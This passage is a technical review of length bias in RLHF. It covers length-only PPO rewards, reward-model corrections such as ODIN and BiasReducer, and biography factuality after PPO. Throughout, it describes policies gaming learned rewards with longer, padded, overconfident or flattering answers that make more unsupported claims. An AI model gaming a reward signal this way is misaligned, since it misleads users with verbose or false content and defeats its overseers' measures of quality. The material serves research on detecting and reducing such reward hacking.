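The three preference datasets got their labels in different ways. For WebGPT, people compared two long answers to an open question, which produced 19,600 pairs. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes is labelled as preferred. For RLCD, a language model wrote the replies to each conversation under different instructions, such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the instruction determined the label without human judgement. Singhal and colleagues used the 40,000 RLCD pairs about helpfulness. The answers average 169 tokens in WebGPT, 236 in Stack and 45 in RLCD.

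The policies started as supervised fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, and the main reward models were the same size. To fit everything on two graphics processors, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. PPO ran for 150 to 200 steps with $\beta = 0.04$. Twelve simulated annotators, created by prompting GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, then compared answers to 500 held-out prompts. With 500 comparisons, sampling error alone can move a win rate by about 4 points in either direction, so many of the smaller differences below mean little.

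| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reward gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Generation caps affect these lengths. Test answers were capped at about 256 tokens, so a mean of 257 on Stack implies that nearly every answer reached the limit. During PPO on WebGPT the cap was 156 tokens, so the average test answer was longer than any answer the reward model scored in training. This may be because the policy had little training in ending an answer, since so many of its training answers reached the cap first.

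### Separating length from everything else

The last two rows of the table come from a comparison at fixed length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from the SFT model and from the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the SFT model's mean reward from the policy's, which compares answers of nearly equal length. They then combined the differences, weighting each bucket by the share $w_b$ of all answers, from both models, that fell into it:

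$$G=\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar R_b^{\,\text{PPO}}-\bar R_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big).$$

$G$ is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that did not depend on longer answers.

Suppose, for example, that answers fall into two length buckets. The SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1. After PPO, the policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The overall mean rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each bucket the gain is only 0.1, so $G$ is 0.1 and the non-length share is about 14%. The other 0.6 comes from moving 60% of the answers from the short bucket to the long one, where answers score one point higher. The SFT model could have gained that 0.6 just by writing long answers more often.

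On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward by 0.82, but only by 0.02 when answers of the same length are compared, so almost all of the gain came from length. About a quarter of the gain on RLCD and slightly more than half on Stack came from other features. Singhal and colleagues offer two reasons for the higher share on Stack. The SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO could gain little by lengthening them, and the reward for technical answers probably depends on features that a longer answer doesn't automatically have.

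Tripling the KL penalty coefficient to 0.12 changed the shares of the gain not due to length to 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. WebGPT's share rose to 15.1% largely because its total gain shrank to 0.20, while the part not due to length only rose from 0.02 to 0.03.

The percentages are approximate. Another table in the paper implies total gains that differ from those above by 0.12 to 0.20 in the standard runs. Also, when PPO raises the average length from 100 tokens to 230, the models before and after PPO probably have few length buckets in common, so some of the equal-length comparisons must use only a few answers.

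Like the length correction for the Reddit summaries, this calculation counts any reward gain from fuller explanations in longer answers as an effect of length. The 98% on WebGPT is therefore the share of the gain that accompanies longer answers, and the bucket method doesn't show how much of that share is a reward for useful content.

### PPO with length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues next removed the learned reward model and ran PPO on length alone. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens and a target of $N$, the reward was

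$$R^*(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\ell}{N}-1\right|,$$

which is 1 at the target and falls off evenly on both sides. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and the usual KL penalty applied. They also tried a baseline with no PPO at all, which draws eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest.

Win rates against the SFT model, with mean lengths in tokens, were as follows.

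| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward, which depends only on how long an output is, did about as well as the learned reward models on all three datasets. This is the paper's best-known result, and it is a serious problem for those models, which were trained on between 18,000 and 100,000 comparisons.

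In direct comparisons, the standard policy, trained with a learned reward model, did slightly better than the length-only policy. The length-only policy won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack. The reward model's gain unrelated to length was also largest on Stack, so it seems to have learned something useful there. Comparisons with the SFT model didn't show this because the SFT model was too easy to beat.

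On WebGPT, training with the learned reward model produced answers almost twice as long as training with the length reward (230 tokens against 118), but the win rate was about the same. The judges therefore don't seem to have cared much about the extra 112 tokens. Length accounted for 98% of the reward gain, but not necessarily for 98% of the gain in quality as the judges saw it.

The longest-of-eight baseline is also evidence that the judges don't simply prefer longer answers. Without any training, it nearly matched PPO on Stack, but longer answers did not help on the other two datasets. On RLCD, the answers it picked averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of the time, while the length-only policy won 64% with answers averaging 98 tokens.

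That is hard to explain with the formula for the optimal policy. If reward depends only on length, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the same for all answers of the same length, so the optimal policy chooses among them with the SFT model's own relative probabilities. Choosing the longest of eight preserves those probabilities too. In theory, then, both methods should give ordinary SFT answers that happen to be long, and at a given length their answers should be equally good. The judges' preference for the trained policy must come either from how each method distributes length over the prompts or from how PPO changes the model on its way to the optimum. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the learning dynamics are helpful in themselves. One untested explanation is that small updates over many prompts teach the model to elaborate in general, whereas the longest of eight draws is often just a rambling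 answer.

The KL penalty seems to matter, but the evidence comes mostly from one dataset, RLCD. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, while the changes on WebGPT and Stack were within sampling error. That RLCD run also overshot its 120-token target by 43 tokens, so it optimised its own reward poorly, and unstable training may explain the drop in win rate as much as the missing penalty does.

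In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) found no such loss. They also trained LLaMA-7B with LoRA, but against a learned reward model, and the win rate against an OpenAI model was 48.2% without the KL penalty and 46.7% with the usual one. They suggest that LoRA already restrains the policy because most of the weights stay frozen. The different rewards could explain why the two results differ. A learned reward model will usually score padding or broken text somewhat lower, while a pure length reward gives any 120-token output the full reward. With the length reward, only the KL penalty and any restraint LoRA adds favour coherent text.

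### Restraining length during PPO

If a longer answer is the easiest way to a higher score, one remedy is to make that route less attractive during PPO. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes:

- raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.12, since larger values stopped the runs from converging
- adding a term to the reward that falls as the answer gets longer
- leaving out answers above a length threshold and replacing them with others from the batch
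- rescaling rewards by their recent mean and standard deviation.

Outputs were still longer than the SFT model's in every run that worked, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. The lower reward is weak evidence of lower quality, because it comes from the same length-biased reward model. The simulated annotators are a better guide, although they may share the bias. They preferred the standard policy in every case, by negligible to moderate margins.

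The results were best on WebGPT. Rescaling cut the mean length from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting policy won 49% of comparisons with the standard policy. Leaving out long answers cut the mean to 127 tokens, with a win rate of 48%. Both policies were practically as good as the standard one at little more than half the length. On Stack, length barely changed (249 or 250 tokens), and the win rates were 45% and 46%. On RLCD, the explicit length penalty shortened answers to 72 tokens, with a win rate of 44%.

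The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, where reward did not increase during training. For WebGPT, this is roughly what we would expect from the 2% figure, because a policy that can't raise its reward by writing longer answers has almost no other way to raise it. Leaving out long answers failed on Stack and RLCD.

The runs with a higher $\beta$ also test the simple model of length from the first section, in which tripling $\beta$ cuts the growth in length to a third. The results fit that model poorly. Growth on WebGPT fell from 130 tokens to 20, about a seventh, while on RLCD it rose from 35 to 38 tokens, so the stronger penalty did not shorten answers there. A close fit was not expected, because these runs stopped after a fixed number of steps and other features competed for the same reward. But developers who raise $\beta$ to control length can't count on a proportionate result.

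### What the reward models learned from the comparisons

The preference data slightly favoured longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the label on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The length difference was also small in the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, where preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

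The reward models tended to score longer answers higher. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for about half the variation in score.

To find out how such a weak rule came to dominate, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data. After each pass, they subtracted the other answer's score from the preferred answer's score for every pair, then averaged this margin over the last four passes. For most pairs the average stayed near zero, so the reward models never learned to separate the two answers. When the average was far from zero, the reward model had almost always scored the longer answer higher, whether or not people had preferred it.

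If a reward model can detect only which answer is longer, the Bradley-Terry fit on WebGPT would give the longer answer a modest lead of $\log(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$. That lead accounts for all the variation in the model's scores, so their correlation with length is very high. PPO then has no larger difference to exploit, and at $\beta = 0.04$ a lead of 0.23 multiplies the relative probability of the longer answer by about 300 at the optimum. The effect on PPO therefore depends on how strong the length signal is compared with everything else in the reward model. Noisy labels make the length signal relatively stronger by hiding the subtler signs of quality.

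Three further methods change the preference data. Length balancing discards pairs until, within each 10-token range of length difference, longer and shorter answers win equally often. Another method keeps only the half of the pairs with middling margins, on the theory that the model learns bad habits from the easy ones. Random-pair augmentation adds 25% more pairs, each ranking a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question, which should train the model to reward relevance over style.

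The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Pairs with middling margins | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Original plus random pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

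Balancing the WebGPT preference data by length left the reward model's accuracy near chance. Loss of data is an unlikely cause, because choosing the longer answer is right for 55.7% of the pairs, so balancing could remove as little as 11% of them. The original model seems to have learned mostly to favor longer answers. Singhal and colleagues did not run PPO against the balanced model.

On Stack, the policy trained with balancing gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and the automated judges preferred them to the standard PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. Random-pair augmentation had a similar win rate of 58%, but its answers averaged 256 tokens, which was the limit. These results are the clearest evidence in the paper that PPO can improve answers without lengthening them, and that automated judges will prefer the improved answers.

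On RLCD, balancing removed the advantage of longer answers from the training pairs, but the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. The model had probably learned to reward something that long replies contain more of, such as specific suggestions, in which case the correlation is partly legitimate. PPO against the balanced reward model gave shorter answers (82 tokens against 94) that won only 44% of the time. Random-pair augmentation lowered the correlation to 0.43, but answers grew to 112 tokens and again won 44%, so a lower correlation on a test set doesn't guarantee shorter outputs. Later researchers redesigned the reward model to ignore length.

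Singhal and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a reward model for harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often the safest answer, and PPO against it did not lengthen the outputs. The direction of the length change depended on the reward model, although some optimisers can lengthen answers regardless of the reward model used. The outputs eventually "started to look strange", so this reward model rewarded shallow features other than length.

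### Does the result hold beyond small models and automated judges?

The most obvious objection is that the models were small. The only larger reward models in the study, built on LLaMA-2 13B, were slightly more accurate than the 7B ones, but Singhal and colleagues report no PPO runs against them. They also warn that their findings may not apply to large proprietary models trained on better preference data.

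Length growth has persisted. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), standard PPO again produced answers close to the maximum length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO doubled its answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A modified GRPO that rescales rewards by length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length (1,178 tokens). This large improvement without extra length agrees with the Stack results.

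The length bias of reward models may have changed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems by checking how often they scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The one built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all did better when the correct solution was concise. The largest gap was 81.2% for concise solutions against 56.2% for verbose ones. Extra words apparently lowered the scores these newer models gave on this task. They might still favour length on open questions, since mathematics problems have right answers that padding doesn't improve. But findings about reward models from 2023 may not hold for current ones.

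LoRA is a smaller worry. Sun and colleagues got a win rate of 47.5% with it, compared with 46.7% for a public model that had all its weights trained by PPO on the same data. The comparison isn't controlled, because the LoRA run was longer and they lacked the hardware to repeat the full training, but the result makes it unlikely that LoRA badly weakened PPO. It is still unknown whether training all the weights would have produced more gain unrelated to length. When Singhal and colleagues used direct preference optimisation instead of PPO, answers also grew on all three datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

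Automated judges are a more serious problem, since every win rate in the study depends on them and they may have the same length bias as the reward models. Newer judges still favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied language models that grade medical answers and found that, for the same question and judge, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even where they were no better on the qualities that matter for safety.

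Still, a simple preference for longer answers can't explain all of Singhal and colleagues' results. Their judges had no preference between answers of 128 and 230 tokens on WebGPT, preferred answers of 148 tokens to answers of 257 on Stack, and rated the longest of eight answers no better than an ordinary one on two of the three datasets. Human judges would have been a better test, but nobody has repeated the length-only experiment with them.

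The hardest objection to settle is that longer answers may really be better. Singhal and colleagues say that answers of the right length are often more informative and useful, and that their length-only result doesn't necessarily mean the preference judgements were wrong. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites their study as a case where an apparent gain in quality was mostly length and not content.

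Their sample answers support both readings. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added seven more sentences, one of which describes a nonexistent magnetic force between the two metals. When asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system, the SFT model gave only a list of links. The policy wrote a detailed answer with code, but for Android, so the extra information doesn't help the person who asked.

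More recent experiments have tried to separate length from content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured what models leave out when a user's preference for short answers is stored in memory. With that preference, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84. Its answers included 70% of decision-critical items, down from 88%, and 23% of optional items, down from 45%. Across the five models together, most of the loss of critical items came from the shorter length. Gemini was a partial exception, since the preference made it about 10 percentage points more likely to miss critical items even when answers were equally long. Longer answers did contain more information, but with steeply diminishing returns, since Gemini's were almost six times as long without the preference and included only about a quarter more of the critical items.

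In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators first compared outputs of different quality, and the better one was nearly always longer. They then judged 300 pairs again after rewriting had reversed which output was longer. This design still could not isolate a bias towards length, because changing an answer's length also changes its content.

Cutting length can also do damage that a length measurement won't reveal. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B Llama model with GRPO against a modern 8B reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. As the penalty rose, answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training.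 A cut of 34 tokens seems too small to explain such a loss through missing content alone. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, so training raised the reward by making the answers more confident.

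## Reward models trained to ignore length

A length penalty acts during PPO, after the reward model has learned to favour long answers. Another approach is to stop the reward model from learning this preference, which length balancing tries to do by discarding preference data. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept all the data and trained the reward model to put the effect of length into a separate score, which they discarded before PPO.

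### Two scores from one network

An ordinary reward model has one output layer, or head. ODIN has two, which read the same internal features of an answer. The quality head gives a score $r^Q$ and the length head gives a score $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the two to the preference data with the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

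This loss alone gives the heads no reason to learn different things, so ODIN adds a length loss,

$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's score follows length perfectly and the quality head's score has no correlation with it. An orthogonality loss, $\mathcal{L}^{O} = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the weights of the two heads towards perpendicular directions, so that they use different features. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}^{R}+\lambda_L\mathcal{L}^{L}+\lambda_O\mathcal{L}^{O}$, with both constants set to 1. A quality head with all its weights at zero would also satisfy the two extra terms, and Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to rule this out.

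The length head is useful during training because length predicts the labels, with people preferring the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. With a single head, the ranking loss would make the score depend on length while the penalty tried to remove that dependence. A separate length head can account for the part of the labels that length predicts and leave the rest to the quality head. But the length head's score is then little more than a token count, which PPO could raise by making answers longer, so PPO uses only the quality head's score, $r^Q$.

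### What changed in the reward model and the policy

Chen and colleagues used 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Both the reward model and the policy started from Vicuna-7B, a supervised fine-tuned model.

| | Ordinary reward model | With length loss | With length and orthogonality losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
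| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Always picking the longer answer would be right 66% of the time, only about four points below the ordinary reward model's accuracy.

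The last two rows are less encouraging, because they imply that the full version of ODIN still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A model that was 69% accurate on both kinds of pair would score the longer answer higher in only about 56%. The correlation with length can still be near zero because it pools answers to different prompts. PPO is affected by how rewards compare among answers to the same prompt, since the optimal policy reweights the answers to each prompt separately. A pooled correlation of −0.03 therefore doesn't rule out some preference for longer answers.

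Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, plotted quality against mean output length, and compared the best scores at each length. They measured quality as 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against Vicuna-7B, with GPT-4 judging answers to 300 open-ended prompts. At every mean length from 210 tokens upwards (Vicuna's own answers averaged 220), ODIN's policies scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with ReMax, a variant of REINFORCE. This was true even though the ordinary reward model's policies had more tuning and could use reward clipping and length penalties.

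Changes to PPO itself helped less. Raising $\beta$ limited length but lowered the quality score. Tighter clipping of PPO's updates gained about 2.5 points, but the benefit became erratic when combined with reward clipping. A length penalty improved the trade-off less than ODIN did. Chen and colleagues say this is because a per-token penalty can cancel only a linear relation between reward and length, while ODIN's training also removed the rank correlation between the two.

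Eight students then compared answers to 60 prompts from policies matched for length. They preferred ODIN's policies at every length tested, most clearly at 260 tokens. The study is small, but matching the lengths makes it more convincing than a raw win rate. In one example from *ODIN*, a user asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The policy trained with ODIN replies in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. A PPO policy trained with a length penalty gives the same correction in 69 tokens, most of them pleasantries.

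Truthfulness hardly changed. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, ODIN's policies scored 34.6% and those trained with the ordinary reward model scored 33.7% to 33.9%, a difference of six to eight questions out of 817.

### A small model to absorb the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had already tried a similar split with two separate networks. The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The "bias-only" expert has 560 million, trains at a higher learning rate and receives its input with random noise added. Training fits the combined output of both experts to the preference data, and PPO then uses only the main expert. The smaller expert's size, fast learning and noisy input are meant to limit it to crude patterns, which the main expert then doesn't need to learn.

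This loss has no term for length, so the method might remove other crude patterns too, but it isn't guaranteed to remove the reliance on length. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.39 to 0.30 for reward models built on BLOOMZ and from 0.28 to 0.22 for those built on LLaMA. The bias-only expert may also have learned some real signs of quality, since in a test with BLOOMZ models it predicted held-out preferences almost as well as the main expert (66.6% against 67.5%).

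The effect on the policy was larger. Starting from a model fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions, standard PPO lengthened answers to prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset by 34%, while PPO against the main expert lengthened them by 14%. Human judges gave the policy trained against the main expert a win rate of 57% against the standard PPO policy and 54% against the starting model, with ties counted as half. If those judgements are consistent, people liked the standard PPO policy slightly less than the starting model, so part of the improvement over standard PPO came from avoiding that decline. Shen and colleagues caution that the human evaluation used few samples.

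### Rewriting answers to hold content fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, change the reward model's training pairs but not its design. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, while others change the content at the same length, for example by removing details.

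If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but switches to B when A is cut to B's length without changing its meaning, its original choice presumably depended on length. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair as biased when more than half of such changes in length reversed the choice, which happened for 47% of pairs. They then trained reward models to score B above the shortened A, and A above an equally long version of A with worse content. These comparisons gave about 412,000 training pairs.

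They also trained 3-billion-parameter policies with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO with the ordinary reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO with ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO with the retrained reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

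The retrained reward model produced a policy with answers about half as long and a raw win rate four points higher. Since automated judges tend to favour length, the higher win rate is fairly good evidence of better answers. ODIN did worse than no PPO. Kim and colleagues had rebuilt it on a smaller model as a competing baseline for their own method, so the result doesn't overturn the original one, but it suggests that ODIN depends heavily on the set-up.

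On pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, the ordinary reward model scored that answer higher 25% of the time and the retrained one 49%. That is a large reduction in bias, but 49% is no better than chance. On RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models score better answers above worse ones, the ordinary, ODIN and retrained models all averaged between 48% and 51%. It's hard to see how a reward model this weak could nearly double a policy's length-controlled win rate. Benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in PPO training. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

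Training against either corrected reward model halved the average output length relative to the SFT model, although in theory a reward unrelated to length should leave it roughly unchanged. Either the SFT model's longer answers were worse, or the corrections went too far and the reward models now penalise length.

### Correcting a reward model after training

Retraining is expensive, and some newer methods edit a finished reward model instead. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the weights $w$ of the reward head. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they estimate the direction $C$ in which the network's features vary with that attribute, and subtract part of the head's weight along it:

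$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the head's output no longer depends on that direction. Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and combines several edits.

Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a test of bias towards style, from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for further training on modified preference data. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against an original and an edited reward model. Claude Sonnet 5, used as the judge, rated answers from the models trained against the edited one as less needlessly verbose, less sycophantic and comparable in quality.

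Other corrections have done less well when retested. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates the effect of length from a reward model's scores and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models still favoured longer answers. Using the corrected scores for best-of-n sampling lowered the length-controlled win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. ODIN's figures have the same weakness, since a pooled correlation can be near zero even when a reward model favours shorter or longer answers.

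### When longer answers are better

The objection that longer answers may really be better also applies to all these methods. If longer answers are better, the scores of an accurate reward model should correlate somewhat with length, and removing that correlation discards part of what people wanted.

A simple case shows the cost. Let $Q$ be an answer's true quality, and suppose longer answers are better on average because they contain more. The simplest score with no correlation with length is

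$$r = Q - b\,\ell,\qquad b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

If $b$ is 0.002 per token, an answer with 100 extra tokens of typical content is 0.2 better but gets the same score as the shorter one. An answer still scores higher if it has more content than is typical for its length, and 100 tokens of padding lower the score by 0.2.

The usual reply is that the aim is to remove only the part of the reward that content doesn't explain. To do that, one needs the effect of length with content held fixed, which is smaller than $b$ if longer answers usually contain more. The studies differ in how seriously they attempt this:

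- Chen and colleagues do not separate the two. ODIN penalises any correlation between the quality score and length, whatever the reason for it. Its small loss of accuracy suggests that little useful signal disappeared on OpenAssistant, but on pairs where people preferred the longer answer accuracy fell by more than four points.
- Shen and colleagues treat whatever a small model can learn from noisy text as bias, and have no direct check that it is.
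- Kim and colleagues come closest, because their rewrites change one factor at a time and a classifier checks that the meaning has survived. But the new labels come from a reward model's reaction to the rewrites, not from people. If shortening A made it clumsy or dropped a useful detail that the classifier missed, preferring B was reasonable and had nothing to do with length bias.
- Liu and colleagues also use rewrites to identify each attribute, but they set the strength of the edit by the accuracy budget, so they may remove some useful signal as long as overall accuracy holds up.

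Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are known. They point out that preference comparisons between answers cannot fully identify which features are spurious. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof holds the test data and the reward model fixed and shows that changing only the SFT model can make the trained policy better or worse.

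Evaluating the trained policies avoids that limit, and length-controlled win rates are a popular way to do it. They are clearly better than raw win rates when policies differ greatly in length, but they don't settle the objection, because a policy that improves by giving fuller answers can lose credit for the improvement. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the retrained reward model's advantage over the ordinary one was 4 points before correcting for length and 18 after, so most of the 18-point gain depends on the regression estimating the effect of length correctly. Human comparisons at matched lengths, as in Chen and colleagues' study, don't need this estimate, but neither method can show which length is best.

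### Lists, confident tone and flattery

Length-controlled win rates also leave a judge's other biases in place, such as a bias toward bulleted lists or a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough to rule out that the bias had shifted to another feature. Twelve reported better results from trained policies or selected answers, but none measured how confident the resulting answers sounded. Lamparth and colleagues' own length penalty had made a policy more confident and less accurate.

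Reward models still have many stylistic preferences. Liu and colleagues used human votes to build a test from cases where stylistic cues favored the answer people rejected. Five reward models released in 2024 and 2025 chose the answer people preferred only 20% to 51% of the time, and most did much worse than chance. Editing the reward head raised the weakest model's score from 20% to 56%, but another model reached only 40% after editing.

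*One Bias After Another* tested reward models for biases towards length, position, uncertainty and confidence. Developers had already trained all but one of these models to have no length bias. The exception, the older DeBERTa model, favoured verbose solutions to mathematics problems. This training may explain why the newer models preferred concise solutions, which suggests that developers can now largely remove a simple preference for length, or even reverse it.

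*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes test pairs for vagueness in which both answers are about the same length. One answer touches on many aspects of a question without detail, while the other covers the most relevant aspect in depth. A test for length bias would not detect a reward model's preference for the vague answer.

Flattery is related to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to other users. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, presumably because disagreement takes more explaining. Rewarding short answers could therefore encourage flattery, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their runs with a length penalty. PPO can exploit whichever of these features the reward model still rewards, which is one reason why correcting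 for length may not prevent over-optimisation.

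## Biographies: more facts, a smaller share of them correct

A longer answer usually makes more claims, and the extra claims can be wrong. Most of the experiments on length measured whether judges preferred the longer answers, which doesn't show whether the added text was true. Sun and colleagues tested this directly in their 2023 work on LoRA by having LLaMA-7B models write biographies and scoring the biographies with FActScore.

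### 183 biographies before and after PPO

Each model got the prompt "Tell me a bio of X" for the 183 people in FActScore's labelled set. ChatGPT then checked the claims using retrieved text.

The SFT model and one of the PPO policies came from AlpacaFarm. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 example answers, trained a reward model on human choices between answers to another 10,000 instructions, and ran PPO on 20,000 more instructions, updating all the policy's weights. Sun and colleagues trained the other three policies with LoRA, starting from the same SFT model and using the same reward model. One had the usual KL penalty, one had a penalty based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure, and one had no penalty.

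| Model | Tokens | Claims | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 121.1 | 19.3 | 39.7% | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| PPO, all weights | 247.9 | 37.1 | 34.5% | 12.8 | 24.3 |
| PPO with LoRA, KL penalty | 170.8 | 26.7 | 39.4% | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| PPO with LoRA, Jensen-Shannon penalty | 199.1 | 30.7 | 38.2% | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 217.5 | 33.9 | 38.4% | 13.0 | 20.9 |

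The last two columns are not in the original results. They come from multiplying the average number of claims by the average precision, so they are approximate. With $n$ for the number of claims in a biography and $p$ for its precision,

$$\overline{np} = \bar n\,\bar p + \mathrm{Cov}(n,p).$$

The product is exact only if length and precision are uncorrelated across a model's biographies. If famous people get longer and more accurate biographies, the true number of correct claims is somewhat higher than the product. For example, if the standard deviation were 8 for the number of claims and 0.25 for precision, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the true number would be 0.6 higher.

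PPO on all the weights therefore added about 5 correct claims per biography and about 13 unsupported ones. Only 29% of the net increase in claims was correct, compared with 40% of the SFT model's claims. The policy's longer biographies were almost as dense with claims as the SFT model's, with one every 6.7 tokens rather than every 6.3.

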